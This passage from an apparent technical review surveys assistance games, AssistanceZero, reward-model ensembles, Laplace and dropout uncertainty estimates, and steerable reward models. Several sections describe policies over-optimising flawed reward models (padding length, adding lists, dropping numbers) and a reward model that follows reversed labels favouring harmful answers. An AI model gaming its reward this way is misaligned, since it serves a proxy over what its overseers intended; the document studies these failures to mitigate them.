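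*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games where a two-player version of QMDP is exactly right, because one action by the person really does remove all the uncertainty. In its example, a robot and a person build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will place one more. Goal A requires both remaining blocks at the side, while goal B requires one at the side and one on top.

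Suppose the person wants A and places a block at the side. A standard learner assumes that people act as if they were alone. Somebody alone who wanted A would always place this block at the side, while somebody who wanted B could start with either position and would choose the side half of the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 - b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

The robot's belief in A rises from a prior of 0.25 to only 0.4. It still considers B more likely, so it places its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person could have placed a block on top instead, but the robot would have taken this as proof of B and again completed B. Whenever the prior for A is below one third, the person cannot correct the robot in time. This robot keeps a full posterior and updates it by Bayes' rule, so its failure comes from its model of the person.

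The robot can do better if it assumes that the person anticipates its response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have it model a person who is dealing with the standard learner and expects that learner to sometimes choose the worse action. With their noise setting and a prior of 0.25, a person who wants B can expect a reward of about 1.76 from placing a block on top and 1.20 from placing it at the side. A person who wants A can expect about -0.24 from the top and 0.80 from the side. The best action now depends on the goal, so the robot can infer that the person wants A from a block at the side, whatever the prior.

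Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has such an action and using it as a signal loses no reward. They prove that the resulting strategies are optimal for these games. Finding them takes computation proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, which is about as much as planning with a known goal takes. The algorithm also checks whether a game is action-separable.

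The class is narrow, however. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so a person with 20 actions can signal at most 20 goals in one step. The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person who uses the expected signals, and the only test was a simulation of this block game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where an action narrows down the goal without identifying it.

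### AssistanceZero: doing the planning in training

When there are too many possible goals to tell apart with one action, developers can still move most of the planning into training. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their Minecraft game, where the goal is one of over 10^400 possible houses in a world of 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

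No computer could store a probability for every possible house. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict how likely each block type is at each position, which takes 11,000 probabilities. These probabilities cannot represent that two walls are probably made of the same material when the material is unknown. But the reward is the number of correct changes minus the number of incorrect ones, so probabilities for single positions are enough to judge the next block. The network's predictions also depend on what has happened so far, so it can revise its prediction for the second wall once the first is built.

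The method extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Besides predicting the house, the network suggests actions for the assistant, estimates the reward still to come and predicts what the person will do. To choose an action, AssistanceZero repeats these steps:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant and samples a likely response from the person.
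2. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
3. It adds both actions to the imagined history and, when it reaches a new situation, runs the network again to get updated predictions.
4. It uses the result to revise its estimate of how good the first action was.

The third step lets the search account for what the assistant would learn. During training, AssistanceZero ran 100 such simulations for every move, and Laidlaw and colleagues then adjusted the network to suggest the actions the search had favoured. With their settings, training comes to about 8 million moves and 800 million simulations.

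They compared the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. The table gives results for 1,000 rounds with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
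| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO could easily build a house when it knew the plan. When the plan was hidden, most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think it failed because it had to use the same noisy signal to learn both to predict the goal and to act on that prediction. AssistanceZero trains prediction and action separately.

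The last row matters most for computing budgets. Without search, the trained assistant runs its network once per move, and it did just as well as with 20 simulations per move. A 2017 consumer graphics card can run roughly 20 simulations per move in real time. In this game, the developers could do most of the computation for planning under uncertainty once, in training, instead of repeating it at every decision. This is compatible with the 1987 result on preparation, which concerns optimal plans in the hardest cases. Houses have regular structures that a network can learn, and the experiments didn't compare the assistant with an optimal one.

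AssistanceZero also helped real people. Sixteen participants each built one house four times after a practice round: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

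### What the Minecraft results leave open

The assistant can safely act on a guess in this game, because a wrong block lowers the reward by only 1 and can be removed with one more action. No mistake in the game is like deleting somebody's only copy of a file, which can't be undone. The assistant also cannot ask questions, because it can only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing. The results show that an assistant can learn from what people do, but they do not test whether it would ask or defer at the right moment, as in the off-switch game.

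The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of keeping uncertainty. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory, the assistant's contribution fell from about 25% of the house to roughly zero, so the assistant needs to combine evidence over time. But they did not test a version that plans for the single most probable house, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from averaging over possible houses and how much from predicting the house well.

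Training also relied on knowing the right answers. It compared each of the network's predictions with the actual plan of the house, which the human players could see on their screens. Developers have no such record of what people value, and people are often unsure of their own values.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. Messages would replace building actions, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. A clarifying question would earn reward whenever it led to a better result, and the trained assistant could ask such questions without searching first. But the tasks would come from a collection written in advance, so the assistant would get no practice with wishes its developers had not thought to include.

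## How much uncertainty do ensembles of reward models keep?

An ensemble of reward models is a rough substitute for a posterior over reward functions. Each member is one reward function that fits the human comparisons, and a few members represent all the others that also fit. The spread of the members' scores measures the system's uncertainty. How much of the real uncertainty it captures depends on what differs between the members, and ensembles that take less compute usually have members that differ in fewer ways.

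### Where the members disagree

Suppose five reward models score answers by adding up weighted features, and they learn from comparisons between prose answers that differ in accuracy but contain no tables. Training adjusts only the weights that affect the recorded choices, so all five models end up with about the same weight on accuracy. Each model's weight on tables stays at its random starting value, say -0.4, -0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The models agree about prose, but adding five tables to an answer changes its score by between -2 and +1.5, depending on the model. This disagreement correctly shows that the comparisons contain no evidence about tables.

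Now suppose the preferred answers in the data were also slightly longer. All five models learn a similar positive weight on length, say 0.2 points per 100 words, so an answer padded with 3,000 extra words gains about 6 points from every model. The data contain nothing like this answer either, but the models agree about it because they all extrapolate the same trend. An ensemble therefore detects missing evidence only where its models extrapolate differently.

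Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem about averaging the scores of n reward models, each treated as a random draw from the possible training runs. As n grows, a policy optimised against this average approaches the policy optimised against the mean of all possible runs, and the difference in true reward between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that mean equals the true reward function, the policy approaches the true optimum. If the runs all tend to make the same mistake, it approaches the policy that is best under the mistaken reward.

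Suppose every model in an ensemble overrates a response by 2 points and also has its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the shared overestimate stays at 2 points. The spread of the models' scores is about 1 in either case, because it measures only the random error.

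The theorem is less useful for an ensemble of five. The difference in true reward is at most a constant times the difference between the two reward functions, and in the worst case this constant is exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest possible score and β is the strength of the drift penalty. With scores between -3 and 3 and β = 0.5, the constant is about 325,000. The result shows what large ensembles can and cannot correct, but it does not guarantee that a small ensemble is close to its limit.

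### Why scores must be centred first

Comparisons between responses determine only the differences between their scores, so each model can add its own constant to all of a prompt's scores. These arbitrary constants can look like disagreement among the models.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Variance | 20.3 | 12.3 |
| Variance after centring | 0.33 | 0.33 |

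Two of the three models prefer A, but a cautious rule that takes the lowest score for each response picks B, because model 1's scores happen to be the lowest. The variances are also misleading, because they are large and make A look more uncertain. Centring subtracts each model's average score for the two responses. Model 1 then gives A -0.5 and B 0.5, the other two models give A 0.5 and B -0.5, and the variances are small and equal.

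Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, build centring into training. For every pair of responses, they add a small penalty to the loss:

0.01 × (r1 + r2)²

This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero and leaves the gap between them free to fit the human choice. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses do not need this step, because the ratings fix the zero point.

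### What must vary between members

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tuned on comparisons. In each stage, a number called a seed determines the random choices. The pretraining seed sets the network's starting weights and the sample of text it trains on. The fine-tuning seed sets the starting weights of the new head and the order of the comparisons.

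Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of each seed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

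They differed much more when choosing among new responses. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not. Models with the same pretraining also shared errors. Summaries that one model picked as the best of 64 averaged a score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Rescoring with the same-pretraining models thus exposed only about half of the overestimate that the others exposed, and less than a third for the two smaller sizes.

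This fits the theorem. If every member starts from the same pretrained network, that network's mistakes are part of the shared error. Pretraining each member separately makes some of those mistakes differ, so they show up as disagreement and partly cancel in the average.

Developers can also vary the data. *POETS* (2026) trains ensembles of policies, but its method would also apply to reward models. It gives every training example a random weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each member therefore ignores about 37% of the examples and counts some others twice or more, which made the members more diverse. However, each member also learns from less evidence. For this reason, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) gave every member all the data in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

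### What each saving removes

Pretraining takes far more compute than any other stage, so the members of most ensembles start from the same pretrained model. Developers can save more compute by having the members share more of the network.

| Ensemble | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | All weights, and the sample of pretraining text | The comparisons and the network's design |
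| Separate fine-tuning | The head, and how training changes the backbone | The pretrained starting point |
| LoRA adapters | The head or small added weights | Nearly all of the backbone |
| Linear heads on a frozen backbone | The head only | Every feature the backbone extracts |

Each LoRA adapter makes only a small change to the same network. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights alone left the adapters too similar to measure uncertainty well, so they added a training term that rewards differences between adapters.

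The term acts on the matrix that each adapter applies to the network's internal signals. If each matrix has eight independent rows, stacking the matrices of five identical adapters gives only eight independent rows, while stacking those of five entirely different adapters gives 40. The number of independent rows is a poor target for training, so Zhai and colleagues use the nuclear norm, a smooth measure that tends to rise with that number.

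The change made the uncertainty more informative. Disagreement among ordinary adapters rose steeply early in policy training and then hardly distinguished good summaries from over-optimised ones, whereas disagreement among diverse adapters rose gradually throughout. On a set of human judgements about helpfulness, one fully fine-tuned model was 68.5% accurate, five ordinary adapters were 71.0% accurate and five diverse adapters were 72.0% accurate. The number of weights trained for the diverse ensemble was only 1.25% of the number in the backbone.

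Such disagreement is harder to interpret, however. Zhai and colleagues fit the five adapters' average score to the comparisons, not each adapter's own score. One adapter can overrate a feature if another underrates it by the same amount, so the spread may not come from five reward functions that each explain the comparisons. Adapters with different weights can also produce the same scores. In *POETS*, raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 steadily increased the differences between policies, without a special term for diversity. A higher rank lets an adapter make more independent changes.

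An ensemble of linear heads on one backbone takes the least compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with three full reward models. Policies trained on the two ensembles reached similar true reward, as judged by a larger model, and the heads needed one pass through the training data instead of three. This supports using heads when full models would share their pretraining anyway. But a head can only reweight the backbone's features, so if those features do not encode whether a claim is true, no set of heads will disagree about it.

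*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes an ensemble of ten independently trained reward models, but according to its appendix these are ten heads on one frozen backbone of about 2 billion parameters. The heads contain only 20,480 weights in total, and the ensemble occupies 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten full models. On four sets of test responses, the average variance of the heads' scores was above 4. Arbitrary constants added to each head's scores could have caused this, so Banerjee and colleagues also measured the variance of the difference between two responses' scores, where such constants cancel, and found that it was substantial too.

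Some of this disagreement may reflect unfinished training. The training loss for a linear head on fixed features is convex, so different heads cannot settle in separate local minima. Heads that train for long enough on the same comparisons should therefore agree about every feature those comparisons involve. Banerjee and colleagues stopped after half a pass through the data, so each head probably kept part of its random starting point. Heads keep the most for features that the comparisons rarely involve, which makes their disagreement a useful signal of uncertainty, but its size depends on when training stopped.

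### Averaging weights instead of scores

Developers can avoid running several models by averaging their weights into one network. Ramé and colleagues introduced this approach for reward models in 2024 and called it WARM. Fu and Xue explain that biases common to all the models can remain after averaging.

Like Fu and Xue's merged network, a WARM model cannot measure disagreement. Merging two models that give a feature weights of 1 and 3 produces a weight of 2, the same as merging two models that both give it a weight of 2. For a linear head on fixed features, merging produces exactly the same score as averaging the two models' outputs, though in a deep network the results can differ. Hahami and colleagues describe weight averaging as giving up information about the distribution to gain robustness. The merged model keeps one benefit of an ensemble, a less erratic average, but the system again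 has only a point estimate.

Fu and Xue compared their merged network with a WARM model made from three reward models trained at different learning rates. When trained with four or six active experts, their network generally led to higher true reward during policy training than the WARM model did, as judged by a larger model. How developers create the variation before merging therefore seems to matter, even though merging removes it.

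### Do ensembles prevent over-optimisation?

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of reward model ensembles on language models in 2023. Their five reward models differed only in the head's starting weights and the order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 46,000 prompts in place of people. In some experiments they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement.

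The experiments used reward models of 44 million parameters to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when some were flipped. Lowering the score when ensemble members disagreed prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but averaging the five members' scores did not prevent it when some labels were flipped.

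Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules still needed a drift penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed one of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensemble members disagreed more as the policy moved away from the training data. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the average score, but only about 20% when training penalised the variance.

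Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human comparisons. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of 64 summaries, its choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. The next table gives the true reward after reinforcement learning on the same task, with the weakest drift penalty they tried and ensembles that averaged their members' scores. The true reward is the score from an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons.

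| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | -1.78 | -1.31 | -0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

The table also helps compare ways to spend a fixed computing budget. Five models of 770 million parameters take somewhat more computation to run than one model of 3 billion. The five smaller models did better than the single large one when they were pretrained separately (2.04 against 1.73), but worse when they shared the same pretraining (1.56). Five models of 220 million did far worse than a single model of 770 million. Diversity can therefore help more than size, but not when the members are very weak. In a similar dialogue test, five separately pretrained models of 770 million and one of 3 billion performed about equally well.

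Even separately pretrained reward models shared several errors. After the policy was trained on helpfulness judgements, about half of its answers contained lists, against about 8% of the answers in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against each ensemble member alone generally pushed the policy in the same direction, so disagreement between members gave little protection against these errors.

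The type of error probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern that all five models could learn, so they tend to affect each model differently. But every member of an ensemble can learn the same pattern from human judgements, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and optimisation can then produce summaries far longer than those in the training data.

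Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the drift penalty for each response by the variance of their ten heads, so that the policy could change more freely where the heads agreed. They trained 80 copies of the language model GPT-2 with this method and 80 with an ordinary penalty. Their method reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, and did not significantly change the average true reward.

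They also prove that weighting by variance cannot increase this risk in a simplified model, but the proof assumes independent errors with known variances, which excludes the shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues found. In the experiment, some or all of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty overall. The ordinary method, as they describe it, has a penalty of strength 1, while the heads' average variance on the test responses was above 4. If the variance was as high during training, the new method's penalty was much stronger overall. A comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty would show how much of the benefit came from penalizing uncertain responses more than others.

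### Estimating a variance from five scores

Even if members had no shared errors, five of them would give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. For K independent scores from a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of

sqrt(2/(K - 1))

Hahami and colleagues give a relative standard error of 71% for a variance estimated from five models' scores. The error falls to 47% with ten models, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. If the true variance is 1, the estimate from five scores falls between 0.18 and 2.37 in 90% of cases.

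Searching over many responses makes this worse, because a cautious rule favours responses whose variance looks low. Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true variance of 1 and their errors are unrelated. With five members, the estimated variance will be below 0.1 for about 18 of them, because their five scores fell close together by chance. The system will treat these responses as well understood and may select one with an inflated average. With ten members, fewer than one response in 1,000 would have an estimated variance below 0.1.

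Coste and colleagues nevertheless found little improvement in the final policy from adding a fifth member, after a noticeable gain from adding a fourth. Adding full reward models also takes a lot of compute, whereas raising the number of heads from five to 100 adds only about 400,000 weights to a backbone that outputs 4,096 features. That would reduce the sampling error in the estimated disagreement to 14%, but all 100 heads would still depend on the same features, so their disagreement would not measure what the backbone gets wrong.

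## Can a single model report its own uncertainty?

A developer can train one linear head on a frozen backbone and calculate its uncertainty with the Laplace approximation, instead of training several heads and comparing their scores. The approximation measures how far the head's weights could move from their best values before the human comparisons became clearly less probable.

### From curvature to a standard deviation

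The backbone turns each response into a list of features z. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. *RewardUQ* sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Fit the weights. Training minimises the total Bradley–Terry penalty over all comparisons, plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which gives the MAP estimate.

2. Measure the curvature. At the minimum the slope is zero, so for small changes in the weights, only the curvature determines how fast the penalty rises. The matrix H records it:

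   H = sum over comparisons of p(1 - p) u u^T + λI

Here u is the difference between the two responses' features, p is the predicted probability of the person's choice, and I is the identity matrix.

3. Invert H. The posterior is proportional to exp(-penalty), so a penalty that rises with the square of the distance gives a bell curve. Its covariance matrix is H^-1, and the curve is narrow where the penalty rises steeply.

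4. Calculate the standard deviation of a score, which is

   sqrt(z^T H^-1 z)

In the formula for H, a comparison gives no information about a feature that both responses have in equal amounts, because the feature's entry in u is zero. The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 when the model predicts a 50:50 choice but only about 0.05 when it gives one response a 95% chance of winning. A small change in the weights would hardly alter such a confident prediction, so the outcome provides little information about their exact values.

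Suppose the features are accuracy and humour, and λ is 4. The training data contain about 490 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in accuracy and not at all in humour. The fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for humour. Each comparison has p = 0.73 and adds 0.197 to the accuracy entry of H, so together they add about 96. With λ added, H has 100 for accuracy, 4 for humour and zeros elsewhere. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√100 = 0.1 for the accuracy weight and 1/√4 = 0.5 for the humour weight. The humour figure is the same as under the prior because the responses in each comparison were equally humorous.

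The factor p(1 - p) changes whenever the weights do, so a developer who keeps adding comparisons has to recalculate the whole sum. *RewardUQ* avoids this by leaving the factor out. In the example, the omission would raise the accuracy entry to about 494 and lower its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.045, while humour's standard deviation would stay at 0.5. *RewardUQ* multiplies every standard deviation by one constant to set the width of its ranges, but a constant that corrected the figure for accuracy would make the one for humour wrong.

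### Why choices need the uncertainty of differences

The same matrix gives the uncertainty in the gap between two responses. The developer replaces z with the difference u, which gives sqrt(u^T H^-1 u).

| | Accuracy | Humour | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Response C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A minus B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
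| C minus B | 0.5 | -1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Within one standard deviation, A's score ranges from about 0.5 to 1.5 and B's from about 0 to 1. A leads B by 0.5, which is ten standard deviations of the difference between their scores, even though the ranges overlap. Both scores are uncertain because the comparisons don't show how much humour is worth. But A and B are equally funny, so learning its worth would raise or lower both scores by the same amount. C also leads B by 0.5, but C and B differ in humour, so there is a 16% chance that B is really better.

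A system that compares separate ranges for A and B, as *RewardUQ* does, would treat both choices as doubtful and might ask a person about them unnecessarily. With ranges extending one standard deviation on each side, this method puts the chance that a person prefers A to B between 37% and 82%. Using the uncertainty of the difference between A and B instead gives a range of 61% to 63%.

Liu and colleagues describe how statisticians use the same kind of model to build confidence intervals for differences in reward. They warn that developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones and collect them from varied annotators, so a valid interval has to allow for dependence between judgements. H includes every comparison as independent evidence, so it is too large if many of them reflect the same annotator's habits.

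### Early tests on language models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter instead of a linear head. The reward is not a weighted sum of these weights, so they replaced the features with the reward's gradient, which measures how much the reward would change if each weight changed slightly. In their experiment, a language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a 70-million-parameter reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model evaluated the selections.

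With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation reduced this over-optimisation. An ensemble also did much better than one ordinary model, and applying the approximation to every member helped further.

But their combined method leaves out some of the uncertainty. It averages the members' scores and calculates the variance of that average as if the members' errors were independent. If five members each have a variance of 1, the result is 0.2 whether their scores agree or lie far apart. Treating the members as rival hypotheses would give 1 plus the variance between their scores.

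Cercola and colleagues used the approximation in 2025 to decide which responses to compare. Their method draws one set of head weights from the bell curve and picks the response that scores highest under those weights. It then picks a rival for its strength, for the uncertainty in its chance of winning, or for a mixture of the two. In the humour example, the chance that a person prefers A to B has a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for C against B, so comparing C with B would be more informative. About 17 such comparisons would halve the variance of the humour weight.

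Averaged over three runs with 1,400 comparisons, the best version of the method predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were random. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, it predicted 63.5% correctly, compared with 54.9% for random pairs. Another reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from measuring uncertainty. The version that reached 63.5% always chose a strong rival and ignored the variance, while the version that chose the rival by variance alone reached 58.7%. Both versions used the bell curve to pick the first response, so a fair test would need a version that looked for strong responses without it. The bell curve also covered only the head, although training adjusted about 6 million weights in the last two layers.

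### Using the last layer while training a policy

Ono and colleagues apply similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. Many current algorithms sample several responses to a prompt and compute each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

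The Laplace approximation gives the probability of such an error. A response's advantage has a standard deviation of sqrt(d^T H^-1 d), where d is the response's features minus the group's average features. In a group of A and B, A's advantage is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so its sign is almost certainly right. In a group of C and B, C's advantage is also 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.25, so the sign has a 16% chance of being wrong.

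Calculating H requires the reward model's training data, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have. Ono and colleagues therefore tested a simpler method, SignCert-PO, which divides the advantage by the length of d. This treats every feature as equally uncertain. In the example, the sign of A's advantage is 2.2 times as secure as C's by this method, but 10 times as secure by the Laplace approximation. SignCert-PO gives responses with insecure signs less weight in training, and gives the least secure a negative weight.

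They compared it with AdvPO, a 2024 method that does build a matrix from the reward model's training data and then trains the policy on a pessimistic reward. The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to reference answers.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Seconds per step, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 7.5 |
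| Three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 7.5 |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 10.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 7.5 |

SignCert-PO did best in two of these three settings and added almost no time. In the other, no method in the table beat ordinary training. Three full-sized reward models reached only 5.9% with Pythia, so the size of the ensemble's members does not explain its poor result there.

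Most of the improvement probably came from giving less weight to responses with small advantages, which doesn't require the features, a matrix or a posterior. When Ono and colleagues weighted responses by the size of the advantage alone, the Pythia model reached 54.3%, which is 85% of the way from 21.0% to 60.0%. They chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all the figures are somewhat inflated, although an independent judge ranked the methods in the same order on the Pythia summaries.

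### Where the bell curve is wrong

Like an ensemble of linear heads, the approximation misses whatever the backbone's features omit. If two responses differ only in what those features omit, u is zero, so the approximation assigns the gap a standard deviation of zero.

The head also extrapolates every trend in a straight line. In the earlier ensemble example, each extra 100 words added 0.2 points. If that weight has a standard deviation of 0.02, padding an answer with 3,000 words adds 6 points with a standard deviation of only 0.6. The posterior assigns zero probability to extra length ceasing to help, because a linear head can't represent that with any weights.

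Ono and colleagues prove that a measure that considers only changes to the head makes the sign of an advantage look at least as secure as one that considers small changes to the whole network. In their tests, the two measures still ranked responses similarly, with a correlation of 0.72. A limited measure like this can therefore help identify the least reliable scores even when it understates the uncertainty.

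A single model makes a different error when people have opposing values. Suppose half of all annotators like humour, with a weight of +2, and half dislike it, with a weight of -2. In 400 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in humour, the votes split evenly. Each comparison adds 0.25 to H, so the model estimates a humour weight of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. This small standard deviation all but rules out weights of +2 and -2, although every annotator has one or the other. The estimate correctly predicts the average vote, but it is the wrong weight to use when serving any one person.

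A developer could start from a prior with two peaks, one at +2 and one at -2. After a user makes a few choices, the posterior might give a 60% probability that they like humour and a 40% probability that they dislike it. The Laplace approximation would centre a bell curve on the higher peak and match that peak's width, which would discard the 40% probability that the user dislikes humour. Hahami and colleagues suggest using a mixture of bell curves when a single curve fits the posterior badly.

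Even with a single peak, the approximation describes only the area around it. For example, if one weight has a wide prior (λ = 0.1) and ten comparisons between responses that differ by 1 all go the same way, the bell curve is centred at 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| | Laplace approximation | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight below 0 | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| Weight above 7 | 0.9% | 6.5% |

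Ten unanimous choices almost rule out a negative weight, but they set no clear upper limit, so the true posterior is lopsided. More comparisons with mixed results would make it more symmetrical. In the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, this kind of error had little effect on when the robot deferred.

The labels can also make the width misleading. Hahami and colleagues point out that hard labels treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike, which makes the stated probabilities less accurate. They recommend keeping each annotator's confidence as part of the label.

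### Variance heads and dropout

Some reward models have a head that outputs a variance as well as a mean reward. This variance measures preference noise, as does the spread in Fang and colleagues' method. The head also outputs a variance for unfamiliar responses, but nothing in the training data shows what that variance should be.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to represent both kinds of uncertainty in one model. The backbone predicts a distribution for each of several factors in a response, and these distributions represent preference noise. The reward is a weighted sum of the factors, and the weights have their own distribution, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The prior pushes most factors and weights towards zero to discourage the model from relying on incidental features such as length. Developers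 can add a Laplace approximation to a finished reward model, but this design requires training the whole model with variational inference.

Dropout is another way to estimate uncertainty from one set of weights. The program scores the response several times, each time with different internal signals switched off, and the spread of the scores is the estimate. If dropout affects the whole network, 20 scores require 20 passes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider repeated passes to require too much computation during reinforcement learning, so they have one model predict a range of rewards instead.

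*RewardUQ* applies dropout to a DPO-trained model just before the final layer, so only that layer has to run again. This still takes considerable computation, because the final layer of a language model scores every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 150,000 tokens, that layer has about 600 million weights, so running it ten times would nearly double the computation for a 7-billion-parameter model.

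The spread from dropout can also come from the wrong features. In the humour example, suppose dropout removes each feature 10% of the time and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. Response A's score then has a standard deviation of 0.33, all of it from accuracy, which 490 comparisons tested. Humour adds nothing to the spread because its fitted weight is zero, although there is no evidence about it. Ten times as many comparisons would not reduce the spread if the fitted weights stayed the same. In a deep network, dropout can disturb many overlapping features and may give a more useful signal, but the size of the spread still depends partly on the dropout rate the developer chose.

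### A reward model that reads example preferences

The methods so far fix the distribution over rewards when training ends. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a model that takes example preferences as part of its input and adapts its judgements to them. A developer could supply one user's past choices and get scores suited to that user without retraining.

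For each response, the model outputs a utility and a confidence score. The gap between the two utilities gives the predicted chance μ that a person prefers the first response, through the Bradley–Terry formula. The two confidence scores combine into a number τ. Together, μ and τ define a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance

μ(1 - μ)/(τ + 1)

If μ is 0.7, raising τ from 2 to 20 lowers the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.10.

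On a general benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one labelled example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model reached 70.2% with no examples, so the model's main advantage is that it can adapt. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in some of the examples, the share of new judgements that followed the reversed preference was close to the share of reversed examples, with an average error of 0.076 for 64 examples. The model also adapted to harmful standards, agreeing with reversed labels up to 89% of the time even when they favoured harmful or dishonest responses.

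Whether τ measures uncertainty is less clear. Training penalises the model for moving away from a uniform distribution, with a strength of λ/N for N examples, where λ is again a constant that the developer chooses. Hong and colleagues prove that the ideal value is

τ = 2 + N/λ

With the preferred λ of 0.1, τ is 12 for one example and 82 for eight. The formula depends on the number of examples but not on their content. If the labels for a pair split evenly, μ changes to 0.5 but τ stays the same. A model that reached this ideal would therefore be as confident after eight contradictory examples as after eight consistent ones.

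The penalty improves μ, reducing the average error from 0.25 to 0.10 in a test with 32 examples. A real network may also learn values of τ that differ from the ideal in useful ways, but the tests with reversed examples measured only which response the model preferred, and that depends on μ alone.

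## What do conformal methods guarantee about human preferences?

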